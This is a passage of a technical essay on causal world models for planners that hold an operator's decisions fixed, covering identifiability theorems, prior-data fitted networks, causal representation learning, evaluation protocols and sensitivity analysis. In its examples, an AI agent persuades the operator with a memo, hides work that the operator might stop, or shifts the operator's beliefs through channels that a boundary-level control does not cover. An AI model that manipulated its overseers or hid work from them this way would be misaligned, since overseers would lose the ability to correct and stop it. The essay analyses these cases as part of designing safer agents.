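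Even then, the theorem would assume an agent that already does well after every change. It doesn't explain how training could produce one, and Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The log that the two factories share is an example of such data. If anything, the theorem gives a builder reason to expect that a network trained on confounded records will fail after some change.

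### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and for every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

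|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate comes from offering the agent choices. In the factory, we could ask it to run a series of fast batches and get either at most k successes or more than k, with its first action indicating which it will attempt. The value of k at which its choice changes indicates the success rate of fast batches.

The guarantee is useful only for agents that can pursue long goals. If δ = 0.1, n must reach 201 before the bound ensures that the extracted model ranks success rates of 0.60 and 0.70 correctly. Even then, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.01 could be zero, which matters for rare events such as a stop-button press. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at immediate goals, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

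The experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could pursue longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the training data came from a random policy, so it had good coverage and no confounding. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent could acquire such a model from ordinary records. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observability and stochasticity.

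Neither theorem applies directly to a predictor trained on records. Both assume an agent that succeeds at decisions, whereas a predictor is usually evaluated on its accuracy under the old policy. The causal information is also encoded in the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. The theorems also don't imply that the network has an output from which a separate planner could read the effect of an action. To extract the model, the builder would first need a capable goal-directed agent, which is the kind of system the surgery was meant to make safer.

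The extracted model would also leave some cuts undefined. It gives the next state for each state and action, but it doesn't determine which of two variables in the same time step influences the other. A planner needs to know this to cut a link within a time step.

### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

A more direct approach is to train a network on causal questions with known answers. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer trained on many simulated datasets. It can then take a new dataset as input and answer questions about it without further training. The mixture of simulated systems serves as its prior.

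Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, use this method to predict the results of interventions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model at random.
2. Generate a table of ordinary records from it.
3. Set the treatment to 0 or 1 in the same model and generate the outcomes.
4. Give the network the table, the treatment and the features of a new case, and train it to predict the outcome from step 3.

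The network has 7.3 million parameters and trained on millions of causal models in two days on one graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on six types of causal system, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than standard regression methods, and about as well as methods that received the true causal graph. It also did better than a network trained on the same simulations to predict outcomes without interventions, which shows that including interventions in training helps. Two further tests used real data on smartphone sales and law students, but the answers used to score the predictions came from models fitted to generally accepted causal graphs, not from experiments.

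In one of the six systems, a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable. The network's predicted distributions were wide, and they contained the true outcome about as often as they should have. This is an advantage over a method that always gives a confident answer. But the result is an average over many simulated systems, so it doesn't show that the answer for a particular factory is right.

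Do-PFN predicts a distribution over outcomes, which mixes ordinary chance with ignorance about the effect. For a batch that either succeeds or fails, this distribution reduces to the probability of success. With equal prior weights on the two factories, that probability would be 0.72 for fast and 0.66 for slow, as calculated earlier. Do-PFN would give the same outputs for a factory known to have exactly those success rates, so a user couldn't tell from them whether the log was enough to determine the effect.

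Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, instead predict a distribution over the average outcome, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They build their simulations from 337 real tables and additional synthetic ones. In each table, some columns serve as features and two others as the average outcomes under each treatment. A random function of the features sets the probability of treatment. Every simulated system therefore has coverage and no hidden confounding.

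On 310 standard test datasets, CausalPFN had an average rank of 2.3 among 12 methods that estimate effects for individual cases. The next best method averaged 3.6. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), CausalPFN has 18.8 million parameters and processes each dataset in about 0.03 seconds. But these benchmarks suit its assumptions. For example, *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the Lalonde datasets, which make up most of the 310, have no hidden confounding by construction.

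Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true averages if and only if the prior contains only systems in which the data identify those averages. A prior that meets this condition excludes the original factory, so on that factory's log CausalPFN would become increasingly confident of the wrong answers, 0.84 and 0.62. They say that the method isn't guaranteed to be valid under hidden confounding. They also found that the network was severely overconfident on types of system missing from its training. Rescaling its confidence to match the observed outcomes fixed this in their tests, but rescaling couldn't reveal a hidden confounder, because 0.84 and 0.62 already match the observed outcomes perfectly.

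*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) uses a prior that excludes no causal system with the given variables, as long as each recorded variable has finitely many values. With enough data, the range of the network's output then matches the range of answers that fit the records. For do(fast) in the factory, the lower end is the 42% derived earlier from the log. The upper end is 92%, which would require that every slow batch would have succeeded at the fast speed. The table shows what perfectly trained networks would return for an unlimited log.

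| Network | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Do-PFN, with a prior of only the two factories, equally weighted | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Bellot and Dhir's network | 0.42 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| true values in the original factory | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Only the ranges show that the log doesn't determine the choice. Bellot and Dhir tested their network on systems with two binary variables, where its ranges covered the correct answers in at least 99% of runs. Larger systems are much harder because the prior has to cover every possible deterministic mechanism, and a binary outcome with ten binary causes has 2^1024 of them. The network in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) returns narrower ranges if the user can state a limit on the strength of hidden confounding.

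Most of these networks also work on static tables. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises the earlier ones for handling only one outcome per case, a serious limitation for a planner that looks several steps ahead. *DCD-PFN* (2026) notes that Do-PFN and similar networks fit the results of interventions as a black box, so they don't give a planner a causal graph to edit.

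### Using a formula instead

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third such network, CausalFM, on 40 simulated systems. It kept the data and the true effects the same and changed only which extra variables each method received.

None of the three was consistently the best. Combining TabPFN, an ordinary predictive network, with an explicit causal formula gave the lowest error when the data included the confounder, noisy measurements of it, or an intermediate variable. CausalFM did best when the data included an instrument, a randomised variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Most methods' errors rose sharply when the confounder was hidden.

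Jung and colleagues also altered the systems. Reversing the confounder's influence left the true effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates shifted considerably. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two networks, which received the extra variables as ordinary columns and weren't told their causal roles. Still, a builder who knows those roles can write down the formula and use a good predictor to estimate its terms.

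### Whether the prior is good enough

When the records are consistent with several answers, the network's answer depends on its prior. Bellot and Dhir prove that, as the dataset grows, their network's output converges to the prior restricted to the causal models that would produce the same data. In the example with two factories, slow has the higher predicted success rate only if the original factory has more than 69% of the weight, however long the log is.

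A network trained on text has no explicit prior, but its training still makes it more likely to give some explanations than others. This may help. If manuals and operators' notes often describe running machines faster when they are in good condition, a language model could use that pattern to infer that the log makes the fast speed look better than it is. A builder can't assume that the model will make this inference, but can collect evidence on whether it does.

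The builder can check the network's prior using only simulations. They construct pairs of systems that produce the same records but differ in the correct answer to the planner's question, then give the network those records. If the network returns a narrow range around one answer, its prior has practically excluded the other system.

Jung and colleagues also tested each method on effects that must be zero, using data from three randomised trials. They asked for the treatment's effect on outcomes measured before the treatment began. In a trial of payments to unemployed people in Illinois, the mean squared error was 0.125 for Do-PFN, 0.005 for CausalPFN and 0.002 for CausalFM. This test can reveal whether a network predicts effects that don't exist, but not whether it handles confounding, because the treatments were assigned at random.

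A builder can run the same check on confounded records. Suppose the machine's condition lasts for a whole shift. Then, in the log, batches just before a fast batch in the same shift succeeded 86% of the time, and those just before a slow one succeeded 60% of the time. A batch's speed can't affect an earlier batch, so a network that estimates an effect of 26 percentage points is treating confounding as causation. Passing this check would be encouraging, but the network's estimate of the effect on the present batch might still be wrong.

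The best evidence would come from similar systems that have both ordinary records and a later experiment. The builder would give the network only the records and compare its answers with the experimental results. Suppose experiments on 30 comparable machines showed that 24 behaved like the original factory and 6 like the other one. This would support giving the original factory a weight of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.07. That weight favours slow, but the threshold of 0.69 is only about 1.5 standard errors below it.

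Good results on machines would be weak evidence that the prior is accurate on questions that involve the operator. To check it on those questions, the builder needs cases in which somebody varied what operators saw or decided and recorded what happened next. Without such cases, the network's prediction for hidden work that an operator stops is an untested guess.

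## Matching the network's internal variables to the nodes the planner edits

A planner can cut the link into "the operator's decision" only if something in the model corresponds to that decision. The variables in the examples so far had names, such as the speed of a batch or the operator's approval, but those in a world model trained on camera images do not. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and it is trained only to make the next list predictable. Information about the operator may be spread across all of these numbers, mixed with information about the lighting and the positions of the tools.

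Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover causal variables, and the graph that connects them, from raw data. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) considers a setting in which hidden variables V₁ to V_n influence one another according to a causal graph, and an unknown mixing function f turns them into an observation X = f(V), such as an image. The learner observes only X and has to find both the graph and an encoder that undoes f.

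*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes causal representation learning from disentanglement, which aims to give each source of variation its own variable. Disentanglement methods often look for statistically independent variables, but causal variables usually depend on each other. For example, an operator's decision depends on the state of the machine. In a causal representation, changing one learned variable must correspond to changing one real variable, and the effects must spread as they do in reality.

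### Why observation alone leaves the variables open

Let T be the temperature of a tool and V the operator's vigilance, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose that they are independent and follow a normal distribution. A network could encode them as T and V, or it could rotate the axes by 45 degrees and encode

u = (T + V)/√2 and w = (V − T)/√2

The new variables are also independent and normally distributed, and T and V can be calculated from them. Any given image therefore has the same probability under both encodings, so no number of images can distinguish them.

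An ordinary forecast doesn't depend on this choice, but surgery does. Suppose a long job heats the tool by 1 and lowers the operator's vigilance by 1. The designers want the planner to take the heat into account and to plan as though the job left the operator unchanged. The result depends on which variable the planner holds fixed:

| Variable held fixed | Change in temperature | Change in vigilance |
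|---|---|---|
| V | +1 | 0 |
| u | +1 | −1 |
| w | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row gives the intended planning world. Holding u fixed removes none of the job's effects, because the job doesn't change u, while holding w fixed removes all of them. A preference for simple models could favor the rotated encoding over the correct one, because the job changes only one variable in the rotated encoding but two in the correct one.

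Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that it does not arise if the hidden variables are independent and not normally distributed, and the observations are weighted sums of them. It does arise if the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two variables x₁ and x₂ there is a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁, such as the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that any observed variable could therefore be mistaken for one of the original independent variables.

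*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version. For two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method that sees only unlabelled observations can't tell the old variables from the new ones.

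The theorem allows a method to succeed on data with a special structure that suits it. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without the true labels.

Data ordered in time contain more information, but not always enough to match variables to nodes. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that gives related views, such as neighbouring video frames, similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations normal. If the hidden variables are normally distributed and change in a simple way, the method recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. They prove that this ambiguity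 is harmless for a planner whose objective doesn't change under rotation, such as the distance to a goal. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that edits a single axis, as the table shows.

Adding actions does not fix the axes either. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that a network can recover both the hidden state and the effects of actions, up to one shared rotation or reflection. They assume linear dynamics with normally distributed noise, and two further conditions:

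- The present state and action must predict a large enough share of the variance in every direction of the next state. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest.
- The action must vary in every direction among cases with the same state.

The second condition is a form of coverage, and a little random variation in the actions satisfies it only in principle. If the random part of the action has variance σ², a network with error δ on the old policy's actions can have error δ/σ² on more varied ones, which is 100 times as large when σ = 0.1.

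### What interventions add

Suppose the builder also has images from days when somebody held vigilance at 0. On those days u equals T/√2 and w equals −T/√2, so both still vary with temperature. The only weighted sums of T and V that stay constant are multiples of V. A learner that requires one of its variables to be constant on those days must therefore recover V, though not its scale or zero point.

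*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves conditions under which a learner can recover the true variables from images. It assumes that the mixing function, which maps states to images, is a polynomial that never gives two different states the same image. If an encoder and a polynomial decoder together reconstruct every image, each encoder output must be a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. One dataset in which an intervention fixes a variable is then enough to isolate that variable. The learner doesn't have to know which variable was fixed, or at what value.

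Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible mixing function and any smooth causal mechanisms. Their interventions are "perfect", meaning they disconnect a variable from its usual causes, though its new value may be random. Each intervention changes one variable. The learner knows how many variables there are but not which one each intervention changed. The theory also excludes hidden common causes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises an earlier result for the simplest case, in which both the mixing and the causal mechanisms are linear.

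| Result | Mixing function | Interventions required | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear case, in *Concept Modulation Models* | linear | one perfect intervention per variable, which is also the minimum in the worst case | order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | one per variable, fixing it at a constant | order, scale and zero point |
| Ahuja and colleagues | any smooth, invertible function | many per variable, each fixing it at a different constant | order and any invertible rescaling, with only approximate recovery |
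| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | any smooth, invertible function | one perfect intervention per variable, plus ordinary records | order, where the graph allows it, and any invertible rescaling |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of variables | any smooth, invertible function | two different perfect interventions per variable | the same |

The result for two variables also assumes that the mechanisms before and after the interventions don't match by a special coincidence. The result for any number of variables requires at least two interventional datasets per variable, and the learner must know which datasets come from interventions on the same variable. A model with ten variables would therefore need at least twenty interventional datasets.

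These requirements are harder to meet for people than for machines. A builder can intervene perfectly on a stop decision by having a random device make it, but nobody can set an operator's beliefs. A briefing is an imperfect intervention because the beliefs it changes still depend on what the operator has seen before. Ahuja and colleagues prove that some imperfect interventions separate the variables into groups but leave the variables within each group mixed. The variable recovered as "belief" might then also reflect the operator's tiredness.

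### Labelling the recovered variables

Even when the theorems apply, the scale of each variable remains arbitrary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the model can't predict the exact outcomes of interventions, although the strength of each causal influence, in a measure from information theory, is the same in every valid solution. A planner can still perform surgery that doesn't depend on scale, such as holding vigilance at its present value or drawing it from the values that the encoder finds in past images. It can't set vigilance to "twice the usual level" without a further measurement.

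A greater problem is that the order of the variables isn't fixed, so variable 3 could be the operator in one training run and the tool in the next. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* describes two models that store a red and a blue block in opposite places. The models make the same decisions if everything that refers to the blocks, including the targets of actions, is swapped too. If any part isn't swapped, guarantees for the separate components no longer guarantee the agent's behaviour. A planner whose code always edits variable 3 doesn't follow the swap, so the builder has to check what variable 3 represents after each retraining.

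The builder can label a variable using an experiment with a known target. If a dataset comes from randomised stops, for example, the variable that the intervention disconnects from its usual causes is the stop decision. Otherwise, people can label some images by hand and look for the variable that tracks their labels. The builder also needs outside information to determine the arrows, because ordinary records can't distinguish between graphs with the same independences. If two variables are correlated, the arrow between them could point in either direction, and a planner that has to cut a link needs to know its direction.

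### A test with lamps and polarisers

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on an optical device whose true variables they controlled. Light from red, green and blue lamps passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera. The five hidden variables are the brightness of each lamp and the angles of the polarisers. The images contain enough information to recover all five, since a network trained with the true settings as labels could do so reliably.

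The first method uses data from separate interventions on each variable, here 10,000 images from each of five interventions and 10,000 without any. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was only 0.285 (1 would be perfect), and five training runs produced very different graphs. On images from a noise-free simulator of the same device, the correlation was 0.891. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the images.

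The second method compares different measurements of the same scene. It found the lamp colours but not the polariser angles, even when one of the measurements was an almost perfect reading of an angle. The third learns from sequences and is given the variable that each intervention targets. It failed on both real and simulated data, where its variables explained on average 9% and 12% of the variance in the true variables. Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine whether these two methods failed because the device violated their assumptions or because training went wrong.

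A method that passed this test could still fail elsewhere, because the experimenters chose how the five inputs depended on one another. The test therefore covers the mixing function but not assumptions about real causal relations. More recently, *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reported nearly complete recovery of two groups of hidden variables from computer-generated images with known intervention targets. The R² values were 0.96 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But the first method in the optical test also did well on simulated images, so a builder would want a test on real ones.

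The success of the network with labels suggests a more practical approach for variables that people can measure. The builder can record the operator's decision and train the encoder to represent it in a separate variable. However, the rest of the representation may still contain the same information. If the model predicts the outcome from that copy, the planner's edit to the labelled variable won't change the prediction.

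### Do-JEPA and the entry point of an action

A simulator can show directly which variable an action changes first. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, September 2026) uses this to train world models that predict the next observation's internal representation instead of its pixels. The method saves the simulator's full state and runs it twice, once with action a and once with a reference action a∅, usually doing nothing. Both runs have the same starting state, surroundings and random numbers, so the difference between the resulting representations, Δz, is the effect of replacing one action with the other in that state.

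Some of their models divide the representation into "slots", one for each object or irrelevant variable. A mask m assigns the action to slots, with shares that add up to 1, and the network then passes the effect on from slot to slot. Two of the training signals are:

- **Effect loss.** This is the squared error in the predicted difference, ‖Δẑ − Δz‖². It works like the intervention-effect supervision used for robot videos.
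- **Support loss.** This compares the mask with each slot's share of the immediate change, y_i = ‖Δz_i‖² / Σ_j ‖Δz_j‖². The loss is −Σ_i y_i log m_i, so it is low if the action enters the slots that really change first.

To test whether the network finds the right slot, Resani and Shi built a synthetic system with four objects in a ring and three irrelevant "nuisance" variables. An action pushes one object, and the effect travels around the ring for two more steps. The action's description gives only a noisy point of contact, not the name of the object. During training, a hidden cause gave the nuisance variables a correlation of 0.95 with the action. Resani and Shi reversed this correlation in the test.

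| Model | Cases in which the action enters the right object | Share of the action sent to nuisance variables | Prediction error | Error in predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no action mask | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0031 | 0.0015 |
| no action mask, with effect loss | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| sparse mask | 0% | 100% | 0.0087 | 0.011 |
| sparse mask, with effect loss | 0% | 100% | 0.0086 | 0.010 |
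| sparse mask, with effect and support losses | 99.95% | less than 0.01% | 0.0034 | 0.0009 |

The sparse mask selected a single slot, as intended, but it selected a nuisance variable in every case. The effect loss didn't correct this, because the network could send the action into the wrong slot and then pass its effect on to the right object. The support loss did correct it, but Resani and Shi also sharpened the mask in that run and didn't test the sharper mask alone, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the support loss.

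Prediction error did not reveal the fault. The misdirected models had larger errors than the corrected one, but an error of 0.0087 doesn't show where the action enters. The model with the lowest error has no entry point for the action, so choosing a model by accuracy would leave the planner with no such link to cut. The misdirected models are more dangerous for surgery because the action can still reach the operator through a nuisance slot after the planner deletes the arrow from the action to the operator's slot.

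A further loss trains the network to learn how effects travel, using the order in which slots respond. With it, the network recovered exactly the four links of the ring in all three training runs. This worked only if each observation covered a single step of the process. When Resani and Shi let up to four steps pass between observations in a larger ring, the accuracy of the recovered links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1, while prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105.

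At the coarser time scale, a chain from A through B to C produces the same data as separate links from A to B and from A to C. Holding B fixed stops A from affecting C in the first case but not in the second. If a message, the operator's reaction and the consequences of that reaction all fall between two observations, the model may therefore misrepresent whether the message's effects pass through the operator.

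### The results from pixels

Resani and Shi also tested the effect loss on models that learn from images. They fine-tuned LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs of runs from the block-pushing task Push-T. They trained a control model on the same runs as ordinary examples, without comparing the two runs in each pair. The effect loss lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to this control, and ordinary prediction error fell as well.

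The improvement depended on which actions the training covered. On 5,000 new pairs not selected by outcome, the error in predicted effects was 11.2% lower than the control's. But among the few pairs in which the block moved noticeably, the error in its predicted displacement was 3% higher. When training and testing both used natural sequences of expert actions, that error was 13.5% lower.

In a second environment, a simulated robot finger pushes a block. Models trained from scratch with the effect loss predicted effects about 20% more accurately when the block's mass and the friction changed, but their ordinary prediction error was more than 50% higher. Fine-tuning an existing model instead changed prediction error by between −4% and +2%, and reduced effect error by 8% under familiar physics and 13% under changed physics.

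These image models store the whole scene in one representation, without slots or an action mask, so their better predictions of effects don't show that the network found a node for each object. Resani and Shi also trained a model on ready-made slots for Push-T images, and it outperformed a method that hides objects from the network. But those slots have no known graph to check the links against. Resani and Shi don't claim to recover causal variables or graphs from pixels.

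Exact pairs also require a simulator that can save and restore its full state. In real trials, the starting state and the noise vary between runs, so the measured differences are noisy and may be biased. Exact pairs are impossible with a real operator, so the builder again depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

### Editing at the system's boundary

Designers can avoid much of this by editing only variables at the system's boundary, such as the message the agent emits and the signal it receives. These pass through the agent's own hardware, which can log their exact values. The program can keep them as separate inputs and outputs of the network, so retraining doesn't change their labels or units. Two examples are the signal from the input terminal in Holtman's ITC design and the text on an oracle's screen.

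An edit can fail even when the variable is labeled at the boundary. Suppose the planner holds the received signal at "no stop", but the camera image in the same planning world shows the operator pressing the button. The network may still predict a stop from the image. The builder has to make sure the planner edits the signal and the network doesn't rely on the same information from another input.

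The larger limitation is that fixing signals at the boundary does not block influence that never crosses it. In the overhaul example, the LCDT planner prepared the parts instead of writing a persuasive memo because it held the operator's decision fixed. If the operator sends the agent an approval signal but carries out the overhaul in person, a planner that fixes only the signal still lets the operator's decision depend on the memo. It therefore scores both actions as an ordinary planner does and writes the memo.

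| Variable | Does the system record it exactly? | Can an experimenter set it? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's message | yes | yes |
| the signal that the agent receives | yes | yes |
| the operator's decision | only if it passes through a recorded channel | yes, for example with randomised stops |
| the operator's beliefs | no | only indirectly, by changing what the operator sees |
| decisions of other people or AI agents | only if they pass through a recorded channel | sometimes |

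The builder can move some decisions to the boundary by changing the workplace. If an overhaul can begin only after the operator signs an electronic form, the operator's decision affects the overhaul only through the signature, which the system records. The same could be done for other people and AI agents that interact with the task through orders or permissions. It doesn't work for beliefs. The system can record an operator's answer to the question "Do you trust this agent?", but the answer is an effect of the belief. If the answer is held fixed in the planning world, the agent can still change the belief and benefit from whatever else the operator does because of it.

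## Testing the answers, and planning when the data do not settle them

A network can pass a test on held-out records and still mislead a planner, as in the factory example. The held-out batches, like the training batches, ran under the old policy, so they only test predictions of what happens when that policy sets the speed.

Even without a hidden confounder, lower prediction error does not reliably lead to better plans. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) compares prediction error with planning performance for a small world model in three simulated environments. Cutting the one-step error by 93% in one environment improved planning less than cutting it by 0.3% in another. On the block-pushing task Push-T, planning improved during the first pass through the training data and then levelled off, while the error kept falling. Reinforcement learning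 researchers call this objective mismatch, because training rewards accuracy on recorded steps, while planning requires accuracy wherever the planner has to compare actions.

### Executing several actions from the same state

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers test world models, and includes about forty works on planning, policy learning and related uses. The most common evidence was image quality and the final success rate of a robot trained with the model, but that success rate also depends on the rest of the training system. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranks policies correctly. Almost none measured how much the model overrates the plans an optimiser finds with it.

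They propose a test protocol based on interventions. Adapted to a causal-surgery planner, it has seven steps:

1. Write down the actions, the time horizon, the outcomes that matter and every variable that the planner will hold fixed.
2. Choose a range of starting states. For each one, list several actions, including some that the past policy would have avoided.
3. Carry out each action from the same starting state. If nobody can restore the state, assign the actions at random across similar starts.
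4. Compare the predicted difference between each pair of actions with the real difference.
5. Repeat the comparison over the planner's whole horizon, with the model running on its own predictions.
6. Stage the edited combinations and score them separately.
7. Let the planner search freely, carry out its highest-scoring plans where that is safe, and compare the results with the predictions.

The test evaluates predicted differences between actions because the planner chooses by comparing actions. In the factory, the true success rates are 0.60 for fast and 0.70 for slow. A network that predicts 0.45 and 0.55 is off by 0.15 on each, but it still leads the planner to choose slow, the better action. One that predicts 0.66 and 0.65 has smaller errors, 0.06 and 0.05, but leads the planner to choose fast. The predicted values themselves still matter if the planner compares a score with a fixed limit,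 as the safety interlock agent does with its ceiling.

The trial also has to be precise enough to measure the real difference. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) proposes an audit that separates this question from whether the model predicts the difference correctly. Before comparing generated robot videos with simulator runs, Chen and colleagues checked their measuring tool, a second network that reads the position of the robot's hands from each video. On the simulator's own videos, it was off by 3.3 mm on average. For commands that an expert would not have given, the path errors of the six world models rose by the equivalent of 10 to 35 mm, well above the tool's error.

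*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a similar score for sensitivity to actions. The score needs exact resets, so it can only be used in simulators. How closely it tracks success at planning is still an open question. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a smaller version of their protocol, with a few matched starts on tabletop tasks, a ranking of three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a trial of the plans the model scores highest. They say this gives weaker evidence than the full protocol.

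### Open loop, closed loop and actions inferred from video

In an open-loop test, the model receives the real history before each prediction, while in a closed-loop test it receives its own earlier predictions, and the policy chooses its actions from them. Planning several steps ahead is closed-loop, so errors in one prediction affect later ones. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of sending the simulated run off course for good, 64% of runs are off course after 50 steps. According to Yu and colleagues, many world models do well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones. For example, a model might predict an operator's next reply well from a real conversation, but after ten simulated exchanges its replies might no longer resemble that operator's.

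Training on videos of people adds another difficulty. Nobody recorded the actions, so another network has to infer them from the images, and the video does not show everything the person knew. Yu and colleagues conclude that interventional predictions are generally not identifiable in this setting, even if testers can reset the environment, because the step from video to action is learned and makes mistakes. For example, the labelling network might count an operator's nod as a signed approval, and the planner would then use predictions about nods to decide what follows from a signature. A test of such a system evaluates the labelling network and the world model together. The strongest conclusions therefore need tests in which the system commands the actions directly.

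### Scoring the edited combinations

An average error over all test cases can hide a large error in the one that matters to the surgery. Suppose an agent can work openly or hide its work, and the operator may or may not stop it. A network is exact for the three combinations in the records but predicts 8 units too many for the fourth, hidden work that the operator stops. That fourth combination decides whether the agent hides its work. The network's average error over the four combinations is only 2 units, and it falls to zero if the tester weights them by how often they occur in the records.

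The last step of the protocol also needs care, because a causal-surgery planner would show an exploitability gap even with a perfect network. Yu and colleagues define this gap as the score the model predicts for the optimised plan minus the score the plan achieves. The factory's planner predicts 0.84 for fast and gets 0.60, a gap of 0.24. In the overhaul example, the LCDT planner's score of 0.62 exceeds the real chance of success, 0.50, only because of the edit.

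The tester should therefore run the chosen plan through the unedited model, which should predict 0.50, and compare that prediction with what actually happens. Checking the 0.62 requires a separate trial in which a random device approves 70% of overhauls, regardless of what the agent has done.

Such a device replaces the operator's decision, but the operator can still react. Someone who has read the persuasive memo and sees the device reject the overhaul may complain, or carry out the overhaul anyway. If the planning world contains an operator who reads the memo and is unaffected by it, no trial can reproduce that world. Hiding the memo creates a world in which nobody reads it, and asking the operator to ignore it measures how well people follow that instruction. Using a simulated operator who never reacts only shows whether the network's predictions match the assumptions the programmer built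 into the simulator.

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that outcome tests also can't check what would have happened in one particular case. A planner that needs such answers therefore relies on an untested assumption.

### What the factory's log allows without assumptions

Often the builder has to decide before anyone has run a trial. The log still confines the answers to the ranges given earlier, 0.42 to 0.92 for fast and 0.31 to 0.81 for slow. The lower end for fast counts only the 420 fast batches in every 1,000 that succeeded. The upper end assumes that all 500 slow batches would have succeeded at the fast speed too. In general,

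P(Y=1, A=a) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) ≤ P(Y=1, A=a) + P(A≠a)

The two ranges overlap, so the log doesn't rank the speeds. No other log of two actions with success or failure as the outcome could rank them either. The top of the range for fast minus the bottom of the range for slow equals P(Y=1, fast) + P(Y=0, slow), which is never negative, and the same holds with the speeds exchanged. Suppose a log has 500 fast batches that all failed and 500 slow batches that all succeeded. The speeds could still be equally good if the old policy ran fast exactly those batches that would have failed at either speed.

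Longer plans make the ranges wider. If the past policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, only one recorded sequence in 32 matches a given five-step plan. The range for the plan's probability of success then covers 97 percentage points.

### Limiting the hidden influence

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming an explicit limit on confounding. Let Γ be the largest factor by which hidden information could have multiplied or divided the odds of running a batch fast. Half the batches in the log were run fast, so if Γ is 2, any given kind of batch is between half and twice as common among the slow batches as among the fast ones.

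Fast batches failed 16% of the time. With Γ = 2, the slow batches would have failed between 8% and 32% of the time at the fast speed, so they would have succeeded between 68% and 92% of the time. Averaging this range with the fast batches' recorded success rate of 84% gives a success rate of 76% to 88% if every batch ran fast.

| Limit Γ | Success rate for fast | Success rate for slow | Better speed |
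|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.84 | 0.62 | fast |
| 2 | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 0.72 | fast |
| 4 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.76 | undecided |
| 9 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.34 to 0.79 | undecided |
| none | 0.42 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.81 | undecided |

The ranking becomes uncertain at Γ ≈ 2.4. Slow batches failed 38% of the time, 2.4 times the rate for fast ones, so at this limit the log is also consistent with a factory in which speed has no effect. In the original factory, the sensor moved the odds from even to nine to one, so the true Γ is 9. A builder who had settled on a Γ of 2 would have confidently chosen the wrong speed.

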